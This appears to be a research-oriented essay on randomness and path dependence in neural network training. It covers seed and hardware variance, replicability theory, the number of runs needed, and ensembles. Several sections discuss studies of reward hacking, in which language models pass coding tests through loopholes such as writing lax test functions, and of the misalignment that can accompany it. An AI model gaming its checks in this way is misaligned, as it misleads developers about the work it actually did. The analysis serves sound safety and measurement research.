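In fine-tuning, the examples stay the same whatever the model does. Suppose half of them show strategy A and half show strategy B, and the model currently uses A with probability p. The expected change in the log-odds of A is then proportional to 1/2 − p, so if the model leans towards A by chance, training moves p back towards 1/2 on average.

Reinforcement learning removes this correction, because the model can earn rewards only for what it tries. One participant in the 2022 debate predicted that this feedback would be the main source of path dependence relevant to safety in future systems.

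A model might pass a coding test either by solving the problem or by exploiting a loophole in the test. Both strategies earn the full reward and start with the same weight. A strategy's weight doubles each time it succeeds and stays the same when it fails. The chance that the next success comes from a given strategy equals that strategy's share of the total weight.

If the loophole succeeds first, it has a 2/3 chance of producing the second success. If it produces that one too, its chance of producing the third is 4/5, and after three in a row its chance of producing the fourth is 8/9. In 42% of runs where the loophole succeeds first, the honest strategy never succeeds, and in 80% the loophole eventually takes over. If the loophole produces the first two successes, its chance of taking over is 96%. As in the urn with strong feedback, early luck largely determines the result, and a developer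 who ran the same program again would have an even chance of getting the honest strategy.

Doubling is a much stronger update than real training uses. If each success raised a strategy's weight by only 5%, the first strategy to succeed would take over in 59% of runs. One strategy would still take over in every run, but which one would depend on many early successes instead of one or two.

Real algorithms show a similar tendency. For two answers to the same question that earn equal rewards, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the effect of basic policy-gradient training, if each question has its own separate parameters, as

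d/dt log(π₁/π₂) ∝ (π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V)

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two answers and V is the probability of earning the reward. The more common answer gains on the other, and the gain slows as the model succeeds more often. Suppose a model uses the loophole 12% of the time, solves the problem 8% of the time and otherwise fails. If those are its only three options, the loophole's share of the successes grows from 60% to about 77% by the time the model succeeds in 90% of attempts, and to about 89% when it succeeds in 99%. The formula describes the average update, so it only widens a lead that already exists. The lead itself may come from the starting model or from luck in the first samples.

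### One reward and three different results

A small experiment with repeated runs shows how much the results of reinforcement learning can vary. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, and they wanted to know whether the decision depended on the content of that reasoning.

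They tested this by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed 40.3% of the original model's decisions. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, measures how much the content mattered. They then trained the model three times rewarding only correct decisions, and three times also rewarding reliance on the reasoning.

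| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +4.6 points | −7.0 points | +11.0 points |
| Correct decisions and reliance on reasoning | +8.0 points | +11.0 points | +6.3 points |

Under the first reward, the effect changed sign between seeds. All three results, including the negative one, were statistically significant in tests that treated each conversation as a separate observation. Such tests can show how one trained model behaves, but not what the reward tends to produce, because they don't account for differences between runs. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that comparisons between rewards should treat the training run as the unit of evidence.

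A comparison of one model per reward could have favoured either reward. Of the nine ways to pair a run from the first row with one from the second, six favour the added reward, two favour the simpler one and one is a tie. The average is 5.6 points higher with the added reward, but the standard error of that difference is about as large.

The change of sign does not establish two stable outcomes either. With three runs per reward, the results could come from a single broad distribution that includes zero. The training method may have added to the spread. It sampled eight answers to each prompt and compared each answer's reward with the group's average, so a group whose answers all earned the same reward produced no update. In the original setup, only about one group in 16 produced an update. In a later run by Mendi and Bent, far more groups did, but accuracy levelled off at about the same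 point. They did not report whether the measure of reliance on reasoning became more stable.

### Does reward hacking appear in every run?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs, in which two small Qwen3 models were trained on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version the model could write its own test function, and a lax test earned full marks. The paper includes 325 runs under 33 training recipes, and its main comparison used eight recipes with ten seeds each.

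Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. Onset varied between runs of the same recipe. When they used five real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. They recorded the last training step as the onset for runs that never reached the halfway mark, so the measure cannot show how often this happened or distinguish these runs from ones that reached it only at the end.

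They also built a simulator that leaves out the network's weights and tracks only how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each problem. Simplified, its update is

new probabilities ∝ α · (old probabilities) + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β lets a success on one problem change behaviour on others. Both depend on the answers that the simulator happened to draw. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, the team predicted the median onset for the larger one with an error of 11.3%. Repeated simulations from the same starting probabilities also gave a spread of onset times broadly like the real one. Luck in sampling answers may therefore be enough to explain much of the variation, without differences in starting weights or rounding.

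Sampling more answers per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. Training can reinforce a hack only after it appears, and a hack with a probability of one in 1,000 per answer has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers and a 6.2% chance among 64. Changes to the training recipe could matter more than the random seed. Four problem orders that the team chose using the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders.

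The experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* also used ten seeds per setting, but with a transformer of only 101,706 weights that multiplied single digits. The scoring program accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. In the setting where every problem had the same wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong started at about 13% and ended at these values in the ten runs:

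2%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 22% and 56%

Half the runs ended above the starting level and half below, but apart from the run at 56%, there is no clear gap between them. Reporting only whether hacking increased would make this spread look like two distinct groups. These runs used the exact average update over all possible answers, so there was no sampling randomness, and the differences probably came from the separately trained starting models. When Li and colleagues tripled the learning rate, hacking increased in all ten runs. The seed can therefore affect the outcome of a task under one setting and have almost no effect under another.

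Experiments with larger models have used fewer runs. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on invented documents that described three hacks, then trained each model on programming problems with two seeds. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model learned to with either seed. The model seems to have mattered more than the seed, but with only two runs per model, the results are compatible with a true rate of learning to hack as low as 22% for each Olmo model and as high as 78% for each GPT-OSS model.

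The seeds differed more in the misalignment that accompanied the hacking. On the Frame Colleague test, one Olmo-7B run behaved harmfully 65% of the time and the other 39%. Most of that difference disappears in the average over all the misalignment tests, where the same two runs scored 12.8% and 10.0%. Golechha and colleagues picked checkpoints by hand, just after hacking peaked, which may have added to the variation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking but no emergent misalignment in models that never received descriptions of the hacks. This different result could come from the setup, so it does not establish an effect of chance.

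### Two readings of the same evidence

On the low-path-dependence reading, hacking follows from a flawed reward and a model able to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that hacking is a structural consequence of optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacking became more common after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in all three models tested, though by very different amounts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the program that scored the answers. Models exploited its biases towards certain words and self-praise on both data sets, but did not exploit a tone bias on one data set or a format bias on the other. These comparisons are strong evidence that the recipe matters, but they change the model or the reward and not the seed, so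 they cannot rule out an effect of chance as well.

The evidence for the high-path-dependence reading is stronger for when a trait appears and how strong it becomes than for whether it appears at all. The two readings are compatible, because stopping every run at the same step can turn a difference in timing into a difference in outcome. If the median onset of hacking under some recipe is step 150, a developer who stops training at step 150 will see no hacking in about half the runs, though all of those runs might have started hacking by step 300.

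Hacking is not always permanent either. In the UK institute's experiments with hints in the prompt, one Olmo-32B run learned to hack and later stopped hacking, and some models forgot how to hack and then learned it again. In those runs, hacking was at most metastable, and whether the final model hacked depended on when training stopped.

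## Repeating a training run

People repeat training runs for three purposes. An engineer hunting for a bug wants the same weights, bit for bit. A researcher who has measured how often a training recipe produces models that cheat on coding tests wants a new set of runs to give about the same distribution of results. Most readers of that research only want the same conclusion, such as that one recipe leads to less cheating than another, even if all the numbers change a little.

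Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A program that reproduces its weights exactly can produce the same unusual model every time, and runs that always end in different weights can still support the same conclusion.

### Why a fixed seed may not give the same weights

Fixing every seed still leaves the rounding free to vary, because computers round after each addition and the order of a sum can change its result. In the standard 64-bit format,

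(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Neural networks usually train with 32 bits or fewer per number, which makes the rounding coarser.

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes several sources of variation between training runs. When parallel threads of a graphics processor add to the same place in memory, they do so one at a time, in no fixed order. Early in a run, the software also times several methods for each operation and keeps the fastest, which can differ from run to run. Separate processes prepare the training data in parallel, so the order of the examples can depend on which process finishes first, even with a fixed shuffling seed.

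In one study, an image classifier was trained 16 times on CIFAR-100 with all seeds fixed and the same software and processor. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. With another network, 16 such runs took between 50 minutes and two hours to converge. In the same study's survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 84% either did not know that fixed-seed runs could vary or were unsure.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared this noise with the noise that seeds control. They trained several copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under each condition. Two copies gave different labels to 14.9% of the test images when only the seeds varied, and to 14.7% when only the arithmetic varied. Letting both vary raised disagreement only slightly, if at all. Fixing only the seeds therefore does very little to reduce disagreement between runs.

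Hardware with a fixed order of operations does not completely solve the problem. Google's TPU chips are built to be deterministic, and the same team used them to train small networks that differed only in the order of the training images. In one condition each batch contained all 50,000 images, so every step used the same sum and the order should not have mattered. The finished networks still disagreed on some test images, because changing the order changed the rounding.

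### The price of an exact repeat

Software can restrict a graphics processor to operations with a fixed order, but these are often slower. On Nvidia's V100 processor, Zhuang and colleagues found that this deterministic training took 1% longer than normal training for one common network and 85% longer for another. For a test network with large filters, it took 2.4 times as long as normal training on the V100 and about 7.5 times as long on the older P100. The abstract gives this last figure as an overhead of 746%, but 746% is the total time relative to normal training, so the extra time is 646%. Summers and Dinneen had a slowdown of only about 15% in their experiments.

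These measurements come from processor designs that Nvidia introduced between 2016 and 2018, so they are a poor guide to newer hardware. They also don't cover training spread over many processors, which is how large models are trained. In that case, the order in which values are summed across processors matters too.

An exact repeat helps engineers find bugs and lets an auditor confirm that a model came from the stated program and data. It gives no information about how typical the model is. If a training recipe produces a cheating model in one run out of ten, and the developer happens to use a seed that produces an honest one, every exact repeat will also produce an honest model.

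### How small a difference is enough

Kwok and colleagues showed that changing one weight slightly could send two runs into different basins. Summers and Dinneen had earlier changed one weight in the first layer of a ResNet-14 to the next available 32-bit number and trained on CIFAR-10 with everything else identical. In their example, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.4 points after three. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 0.12 points, with both networks at about 90%.

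They then ran 100 such trainings, each with a different altered weight, and compared the spread with that from each ordinary source of chance.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All the starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
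| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

The rows are nearly the same because any source of variation that changes the weights at all sets off the same process of divergence. This divergence requires at least one hidden layer. When the researchers made the same one-bit change to a linear model, which has no hidden layers, no test prediction changed.

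Researchers sometimes train two recipes with the same seed, hoping to remove luck from the comparison. The one-bit result suggests that this usually won't work, because almost any change of recipe alters the weights by more than one bit. Sharing a seed may still help when the starting weights largely determine the outcome. For example, they largely determined how long small networks took to learn to tell whether a few bits contained an odd number of ones.

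### Does the variation matter?

The networks in the table disagreed on more than a tenth of the images, yet their accuracy hardly varied. A simple model connects the two figures. Suppose that whether a run gets one image right is independent of whether it gets any other right. If d is the share of test images that exactly one of two runs gets right, and n is the number of test images, then

standard deviation of accuracy = √( d / 2n )

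With d = 10% and n = 10,000, this gives 0.22 points, about what Summers and Dinneen measured. So accuracy could vary this much between runs even if every run were equally accurate on an unlimited supply of images.

Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If the networks' mistakes on different test images were independent, the standard deviation would still be 0.145 points. The small excess implies that the networks' true accuracy, measured on unlimited new images from the same source, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points.

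He also split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Picking a seed that scored above 95% on the full test set would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

Jordan traces the spread to a property called class-wise calibration. For example, among the images that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", 30% to 40% really are cats. When a task has only two classes, this makes d equal to the average error rate, so the error rate and the size of the test set are enough to predict the spread. The prediction matched the measured spread closely on 511 two-class tasks.

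The argument applies only to networks that have trained long enough. After four passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points. Jordan estimates that real differences in quality between networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

By this standard, the fixed-seed runs of Pham and colleagues varied surprisingly widely. A range of 2.9 points among 16 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8, but independent mistakes on CIFAR-100's usual 10,000 test images could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.4. The networks may have differed in real quality, or the test set may have been smaller than usual. Accuracy on one class, pictures of camels, favours the second explanation. It ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, and neither figure is possible with the usual 100 test images per class, but they match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21.

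### Small groups and unusual inputs

Zhuang and colleagues argue that a steady overall score can hide unstable results for parts of the data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise an attribute that few of the men had. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 3.3 times as high for older people as for everyone. The standard deviation of the false negative rate, the share of people with the attribute whom the network missed, was up to 4.6 times as high for men as for everyone. They conclude that chance in training can worsen a model's bias against underrepresented groups.

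Much of this effect arises because smaller groups have fewer test photographs. If mistakes are independent, a group with a quarter of the relevant test photographs has twice the standard deviation, even when chance affects all groups equally. Older people make up 22% of the training photographs, and men make up 5.7% of the people with the attribute. If the test set has similar proportions, group size alone would produce ratios of 2.1 and 4.2. This accounts for nearly all of the result for men and much of it for older people. With only ten runs, the remaining differences could be noise.

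The same caution applies to the team's results for individual classes. The least stable class had 4 times the overall standard deviation on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. Class size predicts ratios of 3.2 and 10 for a typical class, and the highest of 100 noisy estimates will be well above a typical one. Applying Jordan's correction within each group would show whether real quality varies more for small groups.

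The choice of run can matter to individuals even when it doesn't affect overall accuracy. Two medical classifiers from different runs may be equally accurate but disagree about a particular patient's scan, so the answer the patient receives depends on which classifier the hospital bought. Average accuracy over many patients does not reveal these disagreements.

Unusual inputs are a clearer exception to Jordan's conclusion. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several kinds of image. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of object. This pattern also fits the BERT copies, which scored alike on ordinary sentences but very differently on HANS. Low variation on an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence about how much runs will differ on unfamiliar inputs.

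### How many runs are enough?

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem early because their runs vary so much. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues as observing that two runs of the same algorithm may produce dramatically different behaviour. The number of runs needed depends on whether a researcher wants to detect a rare outcome, compare success rates or compare average scores.

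If an outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, five runs all miss it 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring this chance below 5%, or 299 runs if p is 1%. The number of runs needed is about 3/p. If none of n runs shows an outcome, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level.

Comparing success rates also takes more runs than researchers often use. Suppose two identical recipes each succeed half the time. With three runs of each, their numbers of successes will differ by at least two 22% of the time (14 of 64 equally likely cases). A result such as three successes against one is therefore weak evidence that one recipe is better. A researcher needs about 17 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 90% at the 5% significance level.

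The number of runs needed to estimate an average score depends on how much the runs vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and schedules before they retrained one configuration with new seeds, which set both the starting values of the added weights and the data order. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, differing by more than any effect they had attributed to the data or the recipe.

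They then worked out how many runs of each recipe would be enough to detect a true difference Δ in average score when σ is the standard deviation between runs:

n ≥ 2 · [ (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ ]²

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 4.4 points, the formula gives about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than their budget allowed.

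These numbers are rough because three runs give a very poor estimate of σ. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% range for the first answer is about 3 to 400 runs. But the distribution may not be normal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that runs occasionally fail, since the low run did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested answer format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. They suggest that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

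One result, the language of the reasoning, did not depend on the seed. In all three runs, the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek, whereas the original models never reasoned in Greek. An effect this large and consistent can support a conclusion after a few runs, even when accuracy varies too much between runs to support one.

### A formal definition of replicability

Theorists have defined a stricter kind of repeat in which the data change as well. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call a learning algorithm A ρ-reproducible if, for every source of data,

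Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ

S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same source, r is the algorithm's internal random draws, and ρ is a small chance of failure. Later papers call this property replicability. The definition fixes the random draws and varies the data, the reverse of most experiments with seeds. A second laboratory could collect its own data, use the published draws and expect to get exactly the same model. A match would be good evidence that the first laboratory had not chosen its data to suit the result.

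An algorithm can achieve this by rounding its estimates. For example, two laboratories each toss a fair coin 10,000 times to estimate how often it lands heads. Their averages, perhaps 0.503 and 0.497, will almost never match exactly, so each laboratory rounds its average to the middle of an interval 0.1 wide. If the intervals were fixed, the laboratories would often round in different directions for a coin whose true rate was on the border between two intervals. The algorithm therefore uses r to shift all the borders by the same random amount for both laboratories.

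The two laboratories now disagree only if a border falls between their averages. The mean gap between those averages is about 0.0056, so this happens about 5.6% of the time. If each laboratory chose its own shift, their answers would almost never match. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) state in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that even estimating an average replicably is impossible without shared random draws.

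Making two runs agree more often takes more data. To reduce disagreement from 5.6% to 1%, the gap between their estimates must shrink by a factor of 5.6, which takes about 32 times as many tosses because the gap falls with the square root of the sample size. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no method avoids this. For estimates of how often something is true, replicability multiplies the data needed by a factor of order 1/ρ², where ρ is the allowed probability that two runs disagree.

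Learning a rule replicably can require even more data. If exactly one rule in a finite list H is right, ordinary learning needs data in proportion to log|H|, where |H| is the number of rules. Larsen and colleagues construct a problem in which replicable learning needs about (log|H|)^(3/2). If log|H| is one million, that is roughly a thousand times as much data, leaving aside constants and smaller factors. Some infinite sets of rules, such as all cut-off points on a continuous scale, are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but impossible to learn replicably.

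In reinforcement learning, an algorithm must also explore, and different experiences could send two runs in different directions. *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that exploration adds less to the data needed for replicability than earlier results suggested. In a short task with S possible situations and A actions, its algorithm needs data in proportion to S²A/ρ². The best earlier guarantee grew as S⁷A⁷, while ordinary learning needs data in proportion to only SA. With 1,000 situations, the replicable algorithm still needs about a thousand times as much data as ordinary learning, before the factor of 1/ρ². It also needs an impractical amount of computing, and a faster version needs more data.

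These guarantees cover the worst case. Eaton and colleagues designed replicable methods for tasks in which rewards and changes of situation follow linear formulas, and their experiments needed far less data than the theory required. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) weakens the definition of replicability so that two runs may return different models as long as they usually agree on any given input. An algorithm can meet this weaker definition by calling any standard learning method on the order of 1/ρ² times.

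Ordinary SGD on deep networks is far from meeting the strict definition of replicability, since training on a new sample changes far more than one bit of the weights. For these networks, the definition is mainly useful as a benchmark for understanding what "the same result from new data" would mean and why it is hard to achieve.

### What reduces the variation, and what only reveals it

Reporting every run is the easiest way to show how unstable training is. Pham and colleagues examined 225 recent papers that trained and tested neural networks, and found that only about a fifth had repeated identical runs to measure variation. An average alone can hide the possibility of failure. The three Greek runs, for example, average 73.8, but none of them scored close to that. A useful report includes each run's score, what its seed controlled, and whether the researchers discarded any runs.

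Repeating a full pre-training run is expensive, and even the largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million weights. A developer who cannot afford ten full runs can branch several copies from a late checkpoint, as in the experiments on image classifiers. This doesn't show what would have happened from a different checkpoint, and if the outcome was determined before that checkpoint, all the copies will share it.

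Image classifiers stop diverging into separate basins early in training, but their final accuracy stays sensitive to chance for much longer. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting them vary, the spread in final accuracy was nearly as large as when they varied from the start. The spread shrank only gradually as they kept the runs identical for longer.

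Halving the noise early in training also won't keep two runs together if a one-bit difference is enough to separate them. Making training less sensitive to noise is more useful, and longer warm-up did this for Kwok and colleagues' ResNets. Some sources of randomness, such as data augmentation, make results more consistent. Jordan removed augmentation from one set of runs and 80% of the training images from another, which reduced average accuracy to about the same level, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation. In another experiment, doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold.

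Stronger evidence supports ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Summers and Dinneen measured how much ensembles of different sizes varied on CIFAR-10. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it uses five snapshots from a single run, in which the learning rate repeatedly falls to zero and rises again.

| What makes the prediction | Training cost | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two repeats disagreed |
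|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 run | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| Two networks | 2 runs | 0.19 points | 6.9% |
| Five networks | 5 runs | 0.12 points | 4.1% |
| Twenty networks | 20 runs | 0.11 points | 2.0% |
| Five snapshots from one run | 1 run | 0.19 points | 6.1% |
| Five snapshots, each shown flipped and cropped copies of the image | 1 run | 0.16 points | 4.6% |

The snapshots shorten training but not prediction, because every prediction still requires running all five networks. Ensembles also make the most common outcome more common, whether or not it is desired. If 10% of runs learn a bad rule and five networks vote, the bad rule wins a majority in 0.9% of ensembles. If 60% do, it wins in 68%.

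When two rules fit the training data, a developer can address the cause directly by adding examples on which the rules disagree. In the bracket task, these could be strings such as ")(" labeled "false", which a model that only counted brackets would get wrong during training. The examples must be common enough to affect training, unlike the few in MNLI that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut. The developer must also know what the unwanted rule is, which is much harder for a habit such as deceiving the trainers than for a rule about brackets.

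Confirming that a change to the training data worked takes further runs. Suppose the change reduces the rate of a bad outcome from 10% of runs to 5%. A researcher would need about 430 runs with the old data and 430 with the new to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level.
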